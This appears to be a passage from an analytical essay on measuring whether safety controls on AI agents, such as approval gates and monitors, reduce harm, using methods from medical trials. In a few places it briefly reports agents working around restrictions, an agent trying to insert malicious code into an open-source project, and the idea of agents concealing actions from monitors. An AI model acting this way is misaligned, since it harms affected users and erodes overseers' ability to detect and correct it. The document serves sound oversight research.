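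They argue that an individually randomised trial gives a lower bound on the true effect if contamination runs in only one direction, whereas a cluster trial can be biased in either direction. They do not recommend tolerating 80% contamination. Their example is a trial in Uganda of a drug to prevent severe bleeding after childbirth, in which women joined after the six health facilities had received their assignments. The groups ended up with noticeably different numbers of women and different rates of HIV and anaemia, which suggests that the assignment affected who joined. In a gate trial, a manager who knows that one team has the gate might give an urgent migration to another team. Researchers can guard against this by listing the developers, repositories and planned migrations before randomisation and counting each in its original group.

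Health research doesn't settle whether to randomise individuals or clusters. In simulations reported in *Contamination in trials of educational interventions*, individually randomised trials were more powerful than cluster trials in most situations despite contamination, and cluster trials could be just as biased. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* describes mixed evidence on whether cluster trials find larger effects. They did so in a review of 14 trials of hip protectors, but the two designs gave very similar results in 34 trials of better care for depression.

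Contamination between colleagues is unusually direct for an approval gate, since one person's edit to a shared settings file can change everyone's permissions within seconds. A lower bound on the effect is also less useful for a safety control than for most treatments, because a company might read a diluted result as a reason to remove a gate that works. Both points favour randomising teams rather than individuals, provided there are enough teams. With only three or four per group, one unusual team can determine the result.

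### Switching teams on in random order

Some companies will not leave half their teams without a control for the whole study. In a stepped-wedge trial, every cluster eventually receives the control, and chance decides the order. Four teams and five months would look like this:

| Team | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | off | on | on | on | on |
| B | off | off | on | on | on |
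| C | off | off | off | on | on |
| D | off | off | off | off | on |
| Serious losses per 10,000 sessions, every team | 20 | 18 | 16 | 14 | 12 |

The last row shows the main danger, which is mistaking a trend over time for an effect of the control. Losses fall by 2 per 10,000 each month in every team, perhaps because the agent is improving, and the control does nothing. Because most of the "on" months come late in the study, losses average 18 in the ten team-months without the control and 14 in the ten with it. A simple comparison would wrongly attribute this 22% reduction to the control.

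The statisticians Michael Hussey and James Hughes proposed the standard remedy in 2007, a model that estimates the time trend and the effect of the control together. For team i in month j, it takes the form

Yᵢⱼ = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + θXᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ.

Y is the rate of harm, and μ is the overall level. αᵢ is how much team i differs from that level in every month, and βⱼ is how much month j differs from it for every team. X is 1 if the control is on and 0 if it is off, θ is the effect of the control, and e is random variation. In the example, the βs account for the monthly fall, and θ correctly comes out as zero.

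The model assumes that time affects every team equally, and that the control has its full effect at once and keeps it. Approval fatigue would violate the second assumption. Suppose there is no time trend, and a gate prevents 8 losses per 10,000 sessions in a team's first month of use, then 6, 4 and 2 in the next three months. With a separate constant αᵢ for each team, the model estimates that the gate prevents 9 losses per 10,000 sessions, more than it prevents in any month. This happens because the model also compares teams that have just received the gate with teams that already have it. As the early teams tire of the prompts, their losses rise again. The model attributes part of that rise to a general time trend, and so overestimates the gate's effect in teams that have just started using it.

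Estimating a separate effect for each month of use avoids this mistake, though it needs more data. Keeping one team without the control until the end also helps, since the table has no ungated team to compare with in month 5.

A stepped-wedge trial can need fewer observations than an ordinary cluster trial because it compares each team partly with itself. By Hemming and colleagues' formulas, with 500 observations per cluster in each period and a within-period correlation (ρ) of 0.05, an ordinary cluster trial needs about 26 times as many observations as an individually randomised trial. A stepped-wedge trial with four steps needs about 3 times as many as the individually randomised trial if the differences between clusters stay the same over time, but about 19 times as many if the correlation between periods is 80% as strong as the correlation within a period. Development teams change projects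 often, so the true figure may be closer to 19.

The Ugandan trial also used a stepped-wedge design, which relies on strong assumptions about time. Hemming and colleagues think these assumptions may have added further bias with only six facilities. A company that can leave some teams without the control should usually give it to half its teams on the same day and compare them with the other half. The stepped wedge suits a company that has already decided to give every team the control but can't do so all at once.

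### Emergency teams in 23 hospitals

The MERIT trial shows what can go wrong even in a careful cluster trial. It tested medical emergency teams, which hospital staff call when a patient shows certain warning signs, before the patient's heart stops. Like a monitor on an AI agent that alerts a person, such a team reduces harm only if staff notice the signs, call in time and get useful help.

Ken Hillman and colleagues published the trial in 2005, and *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams* (Chrysochoou and Gunn, 2006) reviews it. The trial randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce a medical emergency team and 11 to keep their existing cardiac arrest teams. After two months of baseline measurement, the 12 hospitals spent four months training staff, and the researchers then counted harm in all 23 hospitals for six months. The main outcome combined cardiac arrests,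 unplanned admissions to intensive care and unexpected deaths on general wards.

| Per 1,000 admissions | Without the new teams | With the new teams |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls | 3.1 | 8.7 |
| Main outcome | 5.86 | 5.31 |
| Cardiac arrests | 1.64 | 1.31 |
| Unplanned intensive care admissions | 4.68 | 4.19 |
| Unexpected deaths | 1.18 | 1.06 |

*Do medical emergency teams improve the outcomes of in-hospital patients?* reports a trial in which calls nearly tripled, with no clear reduction in harm. The estimated difference in the main outcome was −0.264 per 1,000 (95% confidence interval −2.449 to 1.921). Relative to the rate without the new teams, the interval runs from a 42% reduction to a 33% increase, so the result is compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or considerable harm.

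Chrysochoou and Gunn think the most likely explanation is that the trial was too small. Its planners had calculated that 18 hospitals would give a 90% chance of detecting a 30% reduction in harm. But harm was rarer than they expected, and hospitals differed more from one another, which raised ρ. The trial's investigators later estimated that they would have needed more than 100 hospitals.

Staff also used the teams too little. Among patients who showed the warning signs and later went to intensive care, staff had called the team for only 30%. If that share applied to all preventable harm, even a team that halved harm among the patients it was called to would have reduced the total by 15%, half of what the trial was designed to detect. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery*, a single-hospital study, reported lower mortality with 48.7 calls per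 1,000 patients, more than five times the MERIT rate. That hospital prepared for 12 months, compared with four in MERIT. The patients and study design also differed, so the comparison does not prove that MERIT would have found a benefit if staff had made more calls.

Contamination may also have played a part. *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams* explains that the researchers did not publicise the study in the comparison hospitals, which agreed to run their cardiac arrest teams as before. But staff there could read about emergency teams in medical journals, and Chrysochoou and Gunn suggest that some existing arrest teams may already have worked much like emergency teams.

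Cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell between the baseline and study periods across the two groups of hospitals combined. Without the 11 comparison hospitals, the researchers might have credited the new teams with a fall that also occurred elsewhere. Chrysochoou and Gunn nonetheless call the goal of early treatment self-evidently preferable, and report that doctors and nurses at their own hospital widely agree that the teams save lives. They may be right, but staff belief is weak evidence, and staff have also believed in many hospital programmes that did not work.

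### Quick tests of routine procedures

NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, has shown that randomised tests can be cheap and fast when the outcome is common. *Creating a Learning Health System through Rapid-Cycle, Randomized Testing* (Horwitz, Kuznetsova and Jones, 2019) reports that a unit costing less than $350,000 a year completed ten randomised projects in one year. The projects collected no new data because the hospitals' records already contained the outcomes.

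The first project randomised the wrong unit. It compared two versions of an alert that reminded nurses to order flu vaccinations. The record system could show different versions for different patients but not to different nurses, so the team randomised patients. Nearly every nurse saw both versions, and after 91,168 alerts there was no difference in how often nurses accepted each version. The alert had other faults, such as appearing in the operating room, so contamination may not be the whole explanation. *Data‐Driven Implementation Trials*, a later account, reports that removing the dismissal button and suppressing the alert in procedural areas cut alerts from 23.1 to 7.3 per patient per day without lowering vaccination orders.

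For the next alert, about helping patients stop smoking, Horwitz and colleagues sorted practices by size and then randomised whole practices. Within four weeks and 15,353 office visits, the version that told doctors they could bill for the counselling had clearly performed best. They estimated that using it everywhere would lead to 1,842 more patients a year receiving a prescription for medication to help them quit.

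In a comparison of 3,267 hospital patients, phone calls after discharge made no difference to how often they needed acute care again within 30 days. The software could not randomise the call list, so staff called patients with odd record numbers and not those with even ones. This works if the numbers are unrelated to health, but anyone who knows the rule can predict a patient's group. A software company does not need this workaround because it can assign accounts with a random number generator.

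A company could use the same approach to compare versions of an approval prompt. Within weeks it could learn which version developers read for longest, or which leads the fewest of them to switch the gate off. Preparation is likely to be the slow part. *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support*, NYU Langone's paper on its alert tests, describes setting up the process as the most challenging phase, because it requires managers' support and better randomisation tools.

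These quick tests can't show that a control prevents serious losses, which are too rare to compare over four weeks. Horwitz and colleagues chose frequent events with short-term outcomes, and they say that testing whether a treatment is itself effective or safe requires a proper clinical trial. A quick test can help a company choose a good version of an approval gate, and the company can then measure harm in a longer trial of that version.

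### Trials of products that keep changing

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adapts much of this advice to AI. Nobody has yet tested whether following its 33 guidelines improves research. They are written for trials that give some people access to an AI system and measure how they perform, but most of the advice on contamination also applies to trials of controls on agents. Researchers should randomise at the level where people affect one another, and use activity logs to check which tools each group used. If treated employees share AI-written templates with untreated colleagues on the same team, an analysis that assumes those colleagues are independent will miss part of the effect and overstate the precision of its estimate.

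People may also behave differently because they know which group they are in. According to the guidelines, participants without the AI may try harder to prove they can match the others, or may lose motivation. In a gate trial, developers who know that an automated reviewer protects their colleagues but not them might read commands more carefully than usual, which would make the reviewer look less useful than it is.

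The guidelines also recommend recording the model's version and keeping it fixed for the whole trial, which may be hard in a long trial. Four new frontier models came out during a 2025 trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology, according to an article by the trial's organiser published by METR, which evaluates AI systems. Updates are a particular problem in a stepped-wedge trial. If the vendor replaces the reviewer with a new version in month 4 of the rollout above, team D will never use the old version, and the analysis will average the effects of two different products.

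Anthropic, OpenAI, Trajectory Labs, Yan, and Wu, Chen and colleagues have tested agent controls, but none of their tests randomised a control in live use and then counted the harm. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) did follow an agent in live use, in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*. The agent, Hyperscribe, listens to medical appointments and updates patients' charts. They compared seven versions on 823 test cases, mostly drawn from real appointments, and the median score rose from 84% to 95%. In live use, the share of clinicians' comments that reported errors fell from 79% to 30% over three months.

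But Shah and colleagues compared versions offline, and the live comments had no comparison group. Comments could have improved because the agent did, or because dissatisfied clinicians stopped sending them. The researchers were also testing changes to the agent, not a control that restrains it. Test scores rose most when they moved to newer underlying models, which they credit more than their own changes to prompts and data formats. A company that introduced an approval gate in the same month as a new model could easily mistake the model's improvement for an effect of the gate.

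Vendors are in a good position to run the missing trial. A vendor that plans to change a default setting, as Anthropic did with auto mode, could choose at random which customer companies get the new default first and which get it a few months later. Assigning whole companies would prevent most contamination between colleagues, and a large vendor has enough customers to avoid MERIT's shortage of clusters. The vendor would still need customers to report their losses, because it can see that its agent deleted a table but often can't tell whether anyone needed it.

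## Harms too rare to count easily

A vendor that randomises a new default across its customers avoids confounding and most contamination, but it still needs enough serious losses to compare. Suppose an agent causes a serious loss in 1 of 10,000 sessions, and a company wants to know whether an approval gate halves that rate. The number of sessions it needs in each group is roughly

n = 7.84 × (p₀ + p₁) / (p₀ − p₁)²,

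where p₀ is the rate of loss without the gate and p₁ the rate with it. The 7.84 reflects two conventional choices. The company accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference, in either direction, when there is none, and it wants an 80% chance of detecting a real halving (80% power). These choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, and (1.96 + 0.84)² is 7.84. With p₀ = 0.0001 and p₁ = 0.00005, n is about 470,000.

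If the company assigns whole teams that run 500 sessions each, and the intra-cluster correlation is 0.001, the design effect is about 1.5. This raises the number of sessions needed per group to about 705,000, or 1,410 teams.

| Rate of harm without the gate | Sessions per group to detect a halving | The same with teams of 500 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 47,000 | 70,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 470,000 | 705,000 |
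| 1 in 100,000 | 4.7 million | 7.05 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 47 million | 70.5 million |

For a halving, the formula simplifies to about 47/p₀. Without clustering, every row therefore involves about 47 losses in one group and 24 in the other, or 71 in total. The trial's precision depends on the number of losses, and rarer harms need more sessions to produce the same number. A company with 400 developers, each running ten sessions a day, has about a million sessions a year. It could study the 1-in-10,000 harm in a year, but the 1-in-a-million harm would take 94 years, even without clustering.

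Smaller effects are even harder to detect. Detecting the hypothetical gate's reduction in serious losses, from 10 to 9 per 10,000 sessions, would take about 1.5 million sessions per group, even though those losses are fairly common.

### When nothing has happened

A company that has recorded no losses can still put an upper limit on how often they occur. If the true rate per session is p, the chance of n sessions without a loss is about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is 3. After n sessions without a loss, the 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore about 3/n. For example, 30,000 such sessions give a limit of 1 in 10,000.

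Statisticians call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require it for side effects that did not appear in a trial. The rule also applies to subgroups. If only 300 of the 30,000 clean sessions touched a live database, the limit for live databases is 1 in 100.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for events before drawing any conclusion from finding none. If a company detects only a share d of the events, the upper limit on their rate becomes 3/(n × d), where n is the number of sessions. If half of the events go unnoticed, 30,000 apparently clean sessions give a limit of 2 in 10,000.

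A clean record under a control does not show that the control caused it. A company whose true loss rate is 1 in 10,000 sessions has a 37% chance of running 10,000 sessions without a loss. If two groups are the same size and the one under the control has no losses, the other must have at least six for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

OpenAI has the largest clean record for agents. In March 2026, it reported no alerts at the highest severity across tens of millions of monitored runs of its internal coding agents. The monitor, a version of GPT-5.4, reads everything the agent saw and did, including its reasoning, and people review the more serious cases within 30 minutes. The monitor did find less severe misbehaviour, such as agents working around restrictions to finish a task.

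If we take 10 million runs as a cautious figure, the upper limit is 3 in 10 million if the monitor detects every event of the highest severity, 6 in 10 million if it detects half of them, and 3 in a million if it detects a tenth. Nobody knows which of these detection rates is closest to the real one. OpenAI says that the monitor flagged everything employees had reported independently, but the cases employees notice are probably the more obvious ones. An agent that deliberately concealed its actions would be among the most serious cases and the hardest to detect.

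The monitor also missed a little under 0.1% of the traffic, mostly from unusual or local setups, which could be 10,000 of the 10 million runs. If something serious happened in 1% of those, the overall rate would be 1 in 100,000, more than 30 times the limit calculated from the monitored runs. OpenAI's record is good evidence that blatant, severe misbehaviour was very rare in its own coding work, but it doesn't show that monitoring reduced harm, because there was no comparison group without a monitor.

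### When the agent, its users or its attackers change

The rule of three works only if future sessions resemble past ones. A new model may fail in ways the old one never did, or a company may give the same model access to a new system. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that changed conditions, whether accidental or the result of an attack, can make catastrophic failures much more common.

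A change in who uses the agent can have the same effect. *SCARCE* (2026), which proposes a method for estimating rare policy violations by language models, treats the violation rate as depending on the share of users who are hostile. In its simplest form,

overall rate = (1 − η) × rate with ordinary users + η × rate with hostile users,

where η is the hostile share. Suppose serious harm occurs in 1 in 10 million sessions with ordinary users and 1 in 1,000 with hostile ones. If 1 session in 100,000 is hostile, the overall rate is about 1.1 in 10 million. If 1 in 1,000 is hostile, it is about 11 in 10 million, ten times as high, although the agent and its controls are the same. OpenAI's employees presumably have little reason to attack their own agents, so a limit based on their work says little about a product open to the public.

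Attackers can also adapt to the controls. Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that a finite clean record cannot bound later harm if an attacker behaves differently after the assessment ends.

### Riskier work and broader definitions of harm

Researchers can get more events per session by studying only high-risk work. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a company's database migration sessions causes a serious loss, compared with 1 in 10,000 of all its sessions. A trial of migrations alone needs 47,000 sessions per group instead of 470,000, so researchers have a tenth as many to audit.

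But migrations produce only half of the company's serious losses, so a trial limited to them takes twice as long to accumulate 71 serious losses. Restricting a trial to risky work saves time only if the researchers can bring in more of that work from elsewhere. The result may also not apply to ordinary sessions, where developers may respond to prompts differently.

Another option is to combine several harms into a composite outcome. Under the definition in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024), anyone who experiences at least one of the component events counts as having the outcome. Suppose data losses occur in 1 of 10,000 sessions and long outages in another 4. If a gate halves both, the trial needs about 94,000 sessions per group. If it halves data losses but has no effect on outages, the composite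 falls only from 5 to 4.5 per 10,000 sessions, and the trial needs about 3 million sessions per group, six times as many as a trial of data losses alone.

A composite outcome helps only if the control affects most of its components, especially the common ones. In the MERIT trial of hospital emergency teams, unplanned admissions to intensive care made up most of the main outcome, and an emergency team may itself send patients to intensive care. Researchers should report each component separately, even when the numbers are too small for a statistical test.

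A composite also counts a brief outage and a leak of customer records as equals, unless the researcher weights each event by its severity. With a weight w for each kind of harm, the sample size becomes

n = 7.84 × Σw²(p₀ + p₁) / [Σw(p₀ − p₁)]².

Suppose 50 minor losses and 0.5 severe ones occur per 10,000 sessions, and a control halves both:

| What the company counts | Sessions per group |
|---|---|
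| All losses equally | 9,300 |
| All losses, with a severe one worth 100 minor ones | 238,000 |
| Severe losses only | 941,000 |

Weighting losses by severity requires far more data than counting them equally because the formula squares the weights. A few severe losses then dominate the total, and chance can easily double or halve their number. The choice of weights can also decide the result. A gate that prevents one severe loss but causes 50 minor ones looks beneficial if a severe loss counts as much as 100 minor ones, but harmful if it counts as much as 20.

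### Counting near misses

A near miss is an unplanned event that could have caused harm but did not. *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of guidelines for intensive care units in India, cites the safety researcher Herbert Heinrich's claim that there are 300 near misses and 29 minor injuries for every major injury. If a similar ratio held for agents, near misses would provide hundreds of times as much data as serious losses. But the guidelines note that Heinrich's ratio, often called a law, was only an estimate.

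The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a near miss in July 2026, during the hacking exercise in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, and a human maintainer refused to approve it. AISI found no evidence that real-world harm resulted, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because of human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

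This near miss is strong evidence that an agent can attempt such a thing, but weak evidence about how well human review works. One refusal in one attempt is consistent with reviewers refusing anywhere from 2.5% to 100% of similar changes. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs, but most belonged to a single sustained effort by one agent, so they are not 19 independent events. The figures also don't give a rate for ordinary use, because AISI ran the exercise without the usual safeguards. The incident was more useful for revealing that AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. AISI is now adding some.

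In a trial, a control can change the ratio of near misses to losses. Here is an invented example in which a gate blocks half of all dangerous actions:

| Per 10,000 sessions | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked by the gate | 0 | 50 |
| Carried out, but harmless by luck | 80 | 40 |
| Carried out, with a serious loss | 20 | 10 |

If researchers count blocked actions as near misses, near misses rise from 80 to 90 while losses halve. They should instead count only the dangerous actions that went ahead but happened to do no damage, which also halve, from 80 to 40. Even this measure overstates the reduction in harm if the gate mainly blocks actions that would have been harmless anyway, such as deletions of scratch copies, because near misses would then fall much more than losses.

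### Pooling across companies

Few companies will ever record 71 serious losses, but twenty companies together might. The analyst should compare sessions with and without the control within each company, then combine the results. Pooling all the sessions first could reintroduce confounding.

Some companies will have no losses in either group. *Measuring the impact of zero-cases studies in evidence synthesis practice* proposes a way to check how much studies with no events affect a pooled result. The analyst adds zero, one, two or three imaginary events to each of these studies and repeats the analysis for every combination. The maximum of three comes from the rule of three. With three such studies there are 4³ = 64 analyses, and a conclusion that changes in many of them is fragile.

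The main problem with pooling is that the companies may use different agents, configure their gates differently and disagree about what makes a loss serious. A pooled reduction of 30% could come from a gate that halves losses at one company and a gate that does nothing at another. Companies would therefore have to agree on definitions before the trial and share accident records that they might prefer to keep private.

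### Surrogates and a heart drug that killed patients

A trial can also use a surrogate outcome, such as the number of dangerous commands the agent carries out. The statistician Ross Prentice's influential definition requires a valid surrogate to be associated with the true outcome and to capture the treatment's effect on it. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls his criteria a very high and probably unrealistic standard, because a treatment nearly always has some effect that does not pass through the surrogate.

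In Manyara and colleagues' more practical test, a treatment's effect on the surrogate must predict its effect on the outcome that matters. It is not enough for people with a worse surrogate to have worse outcomes. Blood pressure meets this test better than most surrogates. In 123 trials with 613,815 participants, treatments that lowered blood pressure more also prevented more strokes and heart failure. Even so, Manyara and colleagues say a different kind of treatment, such as a procedure on the nerves of the kidney, would need its own evidence.

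Counting dangerous commands can replace counting serious losses in a test of an agent control only if there is evidence that serious losses are more common in sessions with more dangerous commands, and that controls that reduce dangerous commands more also reduce losses more. The evidence would also have to come from similar controls, agents and work. No such evidence exists for agents.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows that a treatment can reduce a warning sign of harm without reducing the harm itself. After a heart attack, patients with many extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* explains that the trial tested whether suppressing those beats with drugs would reduce the risk. The drugs suppressed the beats, but *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the 755 patients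 assigned to encainide or flecainide had 2.5 times the mortality of the 743 assigned to a placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The researchers stopped the trial early, after an average of ten months.

An approval gate could fail in a similar way if fewer dangerous commands ran but developers removed the sandbox because they were tired of the gate's prompts. The number of blocked commands is an even worse surrogate, because blocking more harmless commands raises it.

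CAST also illustrates a drawback of studying only high-risk cases. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended its result from a narrow group of high-risk patients to people with quite different heart conditions.

Researchers can also reject a surrogate too quickly. In a British trial of screening for ovarian cancer, screening reduced the number of cancers found at the most advanced stage but did not reduce deaths, and some researchers concluded that advanced cancer is a poor surrogate. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* disputes that conclusion using simulated cancer screening trials, which had 76% power to detect an effect on advanced cancer but only 37% power to detect one on deaths. A real reduction in deaths would therefore often fail to reach statistical significance, so one trial cannot settle whether the surrogate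 is valid. This objection does not apply to CAST, because deaths clearly increased in that trial.

Researchers who use a surrogate should still count serious losses, as Manyara and colleagues recommend, even if the trial is too small to test for a difference in them. Trials that rely on surrogates are usually small and short, so they also tend to miss harms that the treatment itself causes.

### Looking at the results before the end

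A company running a year-long trial will see serious losses as they happen, and someone will want to stop the trial as soon as the result looks clear. With an ordinary statistical test, stopping this way makes a false positive much more likely, because the difference between the groups drifts up and down by chance. A company that tests every week and stops at the first significant result has dozens of opportunities to get a false positive, instead of the one it would have with a single test at the end.

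Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulated a medical trial of a treatment that had no effect. Checking the data 20 times raised the false positive rate from the intended 2.5% to 14.8%. The rate can reach 100% with unlimited data and no limit on the number of checks, according to *Always Valid Inference* (2015).

If the company can decide in advance when it will check the results, it can use a group sequential design, which sets a stricter threshold for each check so that the total risk of a false positive stays at 2.5%. With an anytime-valid test, it can check whenever it likes. Sokolova and Sokolov explain such tests as a series of bets, an idea that suits rare losses well.

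Suppose the two groups run equal numbers of sessions. The analyst starts with $1. Before each serious loss, the analyst bets a third of the current money that the loss will occur in the group without the gate. If the gate has no effect, each loss is equally likely to fall in either group, so the bets are fair. After a losses without the gate and b losses with it, the analyst has

(4/3)^a × (2/3)^b dollars.

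With fair bets, the chance of ever reaching $40 is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%, however often the analyst checks the total, so the company can stop and conclude that the gate works as soon as the total reaches $40. The analyst has about $3 after 25 losses in the ungated group and 15 in the gated group, but about $97 if the split is 30 and 10. If the gate halves losses, reaching $40 takes about 65 losses on average, though an unlucky trial could need far more. If the company randomly assigns whole teams, the analyst should bet only on each team's first loss, because losses within a team are not independent.

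This freedom can reduce statistical power. In Sokolova and Sokolov's simulation of an effective treatment with 20 scheduled looks, the betting test had 72.3% power and the group sequential design had 86.1%. With a look after every pair of patients, the reported power was 75% for betting and only 10% for the group sequential design. The 10% is probably an artifact of the simulation, because that design also produced 4.3% false positives instead of 2.5%, and the usual large-sample formula gives about 85% power for a continuous version of the same boundary. The better reason to choose an anytime-valid test is that a company often cannot predict when it will look at the data.

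Companies can also use betting to pool their results. If three companies run independent trials and finish with $4, $3 and $5, the product is $60, which exceeds the threshold although no single result comes close. This shows only that the gate works in at least one of the companies. Sokolova and Sokolov warn that being able to multiply results does not by itself justify pooling them, since separate studies rarely test exactly the same claim.

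In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) apply the method to audits in which each result influences what the auditor tests next. They sometimes reach a conclusion after as few as 20 observations. But ruling out a failure is harder than finding one, because passing such an audit shows that a system is robust only if the auditor's strategy would eventually have found any failure that existed.

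### Catastrophes that no trial could count

For the worst harms, even an extremely low rate may be too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if a billion people run agents continuously, failures with a probability of one in a billion can happen many times. An upper bound on the failure rate of 3 in 10 million runs would allow up to 300 events a year at a billion runs a year. Lowering that bound to one event a year would take 3 billion clean runs, assuming perfect detection and no change in the agents or their users.

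The paper proposes a way to estimate such probabilities without waiting for the events. Researchers alter a model so that it fails much more often, then correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 100,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful run, that run counts as 1/100,000 of an event. Averaging over all runs gives an estimate for the original model. The estimate becomes very unreliable, and may be far too low, if the altered model rarely produces a kind of failure that accounts for much of the original's risk. The method estimates how often a model produces the harmful behaviour under chosen conditions, not how much damage it would do in live use.

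Another approach is to divide a catastrophe into steps and test whether an agent can complete each one. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider a task with four steps, where an agent has failed ten times at each. They ask how many attempts the agent could make in live use while its chance of completing the whole task stays below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but 10 if it keeps its progress. For the same test results, the number of attempts that can be allowed therefore depends heavily on whether the agent can save files, accounts or access between attempts.

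The calculation assumes that an agent in live use is no more likely to succeed at any step than it was in the test, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the test does not check this. The assumption can be false if successes at different steps share a cause. If two steps each succeed 1% of the time independently, both succeed once in 10,000 attempts. If one leaked password makes both succeed, the rate is 1 in 100. Layered controls have the same weakness. Three controls that each miss 10% of dangerous actions let through 1 in 1,000 if their misses are independent, but 1 in 10 if they all miss the same actions.

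A trial that measures more common losses can show that people keep a control on and that it prevents accidents in live use, but it cannot show that the control would prevent a catastrophe, which may have different causes. For example, a control that stops an agent from deleting a table by mistake may fail against an attacker trying to get past the reviewer.

A company can still have good reason to keep a control it cannot test against the worst outcomes. If a catastrophe would cost $10 billion and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year, halving that chance is worth $50,000 a year. But the initial probability and the halving would both be judgements, and a company that uses them to justify a control should say so.

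## Learning from changes over time

When a company switches a control on for everyone at once, the only sessions without the control are earlier ones. The company can then compare harm before and after the switch, often using records it already has. But in such a before-and-after study, anything else that changed between the two periods looks like an effect of the control.

### Amazon's outages in March 2026

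Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes one that lasted six hours and locked shoppers out of checkout. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* puts the reported losses at 120,000 orders for an outage on 2 March and 6.3 million for another on 5 March.

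Accounts differ on what Amazon did next. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presents this rule as fact. But Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false. It also says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools, in which an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

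Canadian Occupational Safety also describes a 90-day "code safety reset", reported from internal documents, that added approvals, documentation and automated checks for about 335 critical systems. This may be compatible with Amazon's denial, because requiring extra approval for every critical change is not specific to AI. To learn from Amazon whether human sign-off makes AI-assisted changes safer, researchers would first have to establish that Amazon required it.

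Suppose severe outages halved in the three months after the reset began. The extra reviews might be the reason, but outages could already have been falling, for example because engineers were learning to use new tools. Outages could also have been rising before the reset. According to the Financial Times, an internal document linked "GenAI-assisted changes" to a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of the previous year, though someone deleted the reference before the meeting the document was written for. If outages had been rising since then, the reviews could have prevented some even if the total only held steady.

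Other changes at the same time are just as hard to rule out. The reset combined several measures, and Amazon also updated its internal guidance. Roytburg reports that the company had laid off about 14,000 corporate workers in October and another 16,000 in January. The layoffs may have affected how many changes engineers made and who was available to check them.

### Controls that follow a bad spell

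A control introduced after an unusually bad week will often appear to work even if it does nothing. An unusually bad week is partly due to chance, and the next week is unlikely to be as unlucky. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* traces the idea to Francis Galton, who found that tall parents have, on average, children shorter than themselves, and warns that people can easily mistake it for the effect of a programme.

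Suppose a company averages two severe incidents a month, with no trend, and the incidents are independent. It decides to add an approval gate after the first month with five or more, which occurs about once every year and a half. The months that trigger this decision average 5.4 incidents. If the gate has no effect, the months that follow still average 2, so a before-and-after comparison would make it seem to prevent 63% of incidents.

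The same thing happens when a company gives a control to its worst teams. If the spread between teams stays the same from quarter to quarter, a reasonable prediction for one team is

next quarter = average + r × (this quarter − average),

where r is the correlation between a team's incidents in one quarter and the next. If the average is 10 incidents, r is 0.4 and a team has just had 20, its expected number next quarter is 14. That is a fall of 30% before anyone does anything. The company can estimate r from quarters before the control existed.

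A company can reduce the problem by averaging over the year before the change, instead of using only the month that prompted it. It can also compare the team with others that had an equally bad quarter but did not get the control.

### Fitting the trend

An interrupted time series uses many measurements before and after a change to estimate what would have happened without it. Kontopantelis, Doran and colleagues (2015), in *Regression based quasi-experimental approach when randomisation is not an option*, call it arguably the "next best" approach when researchers cannot randomise. The usual model is

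Y = b₀ + b₁·time + b₂·after + b₃·time since the change.

Y is the amount of harm in a given month, "time" counts months from the start of the study, and "after" is 0 before the change and 1 from then on. "Time since the change" is 0 until the control starts and then counts the months that have passed. The coefficients have these meanings:

- b₀ is the level of harm at time zero, according to the fitted line.
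- b₁ is the monthly trend before the change.
- b₂ is the immediate jump or drop when the control starts.
- b₃ is the change in the monthly trend afterwards.

Here is an invented series of minor incidents per 1,000 sessions at a company that switches on a gate at the start of month 7:

| Gate off | Incidents | Gate on | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 31 | Month 7 | 17 |
| Month 2 | 27 | Month 8 | 17 |
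| Month 3 | 26 | Month 9 | 15 |
| Month 4 | 24 | Month 10 | 11 |
| Month 5 | 21 | Month 11 | 10 |
| Month 6 | 21 | Month 12 | 8 |
| Average | 25 | Average | 13 |

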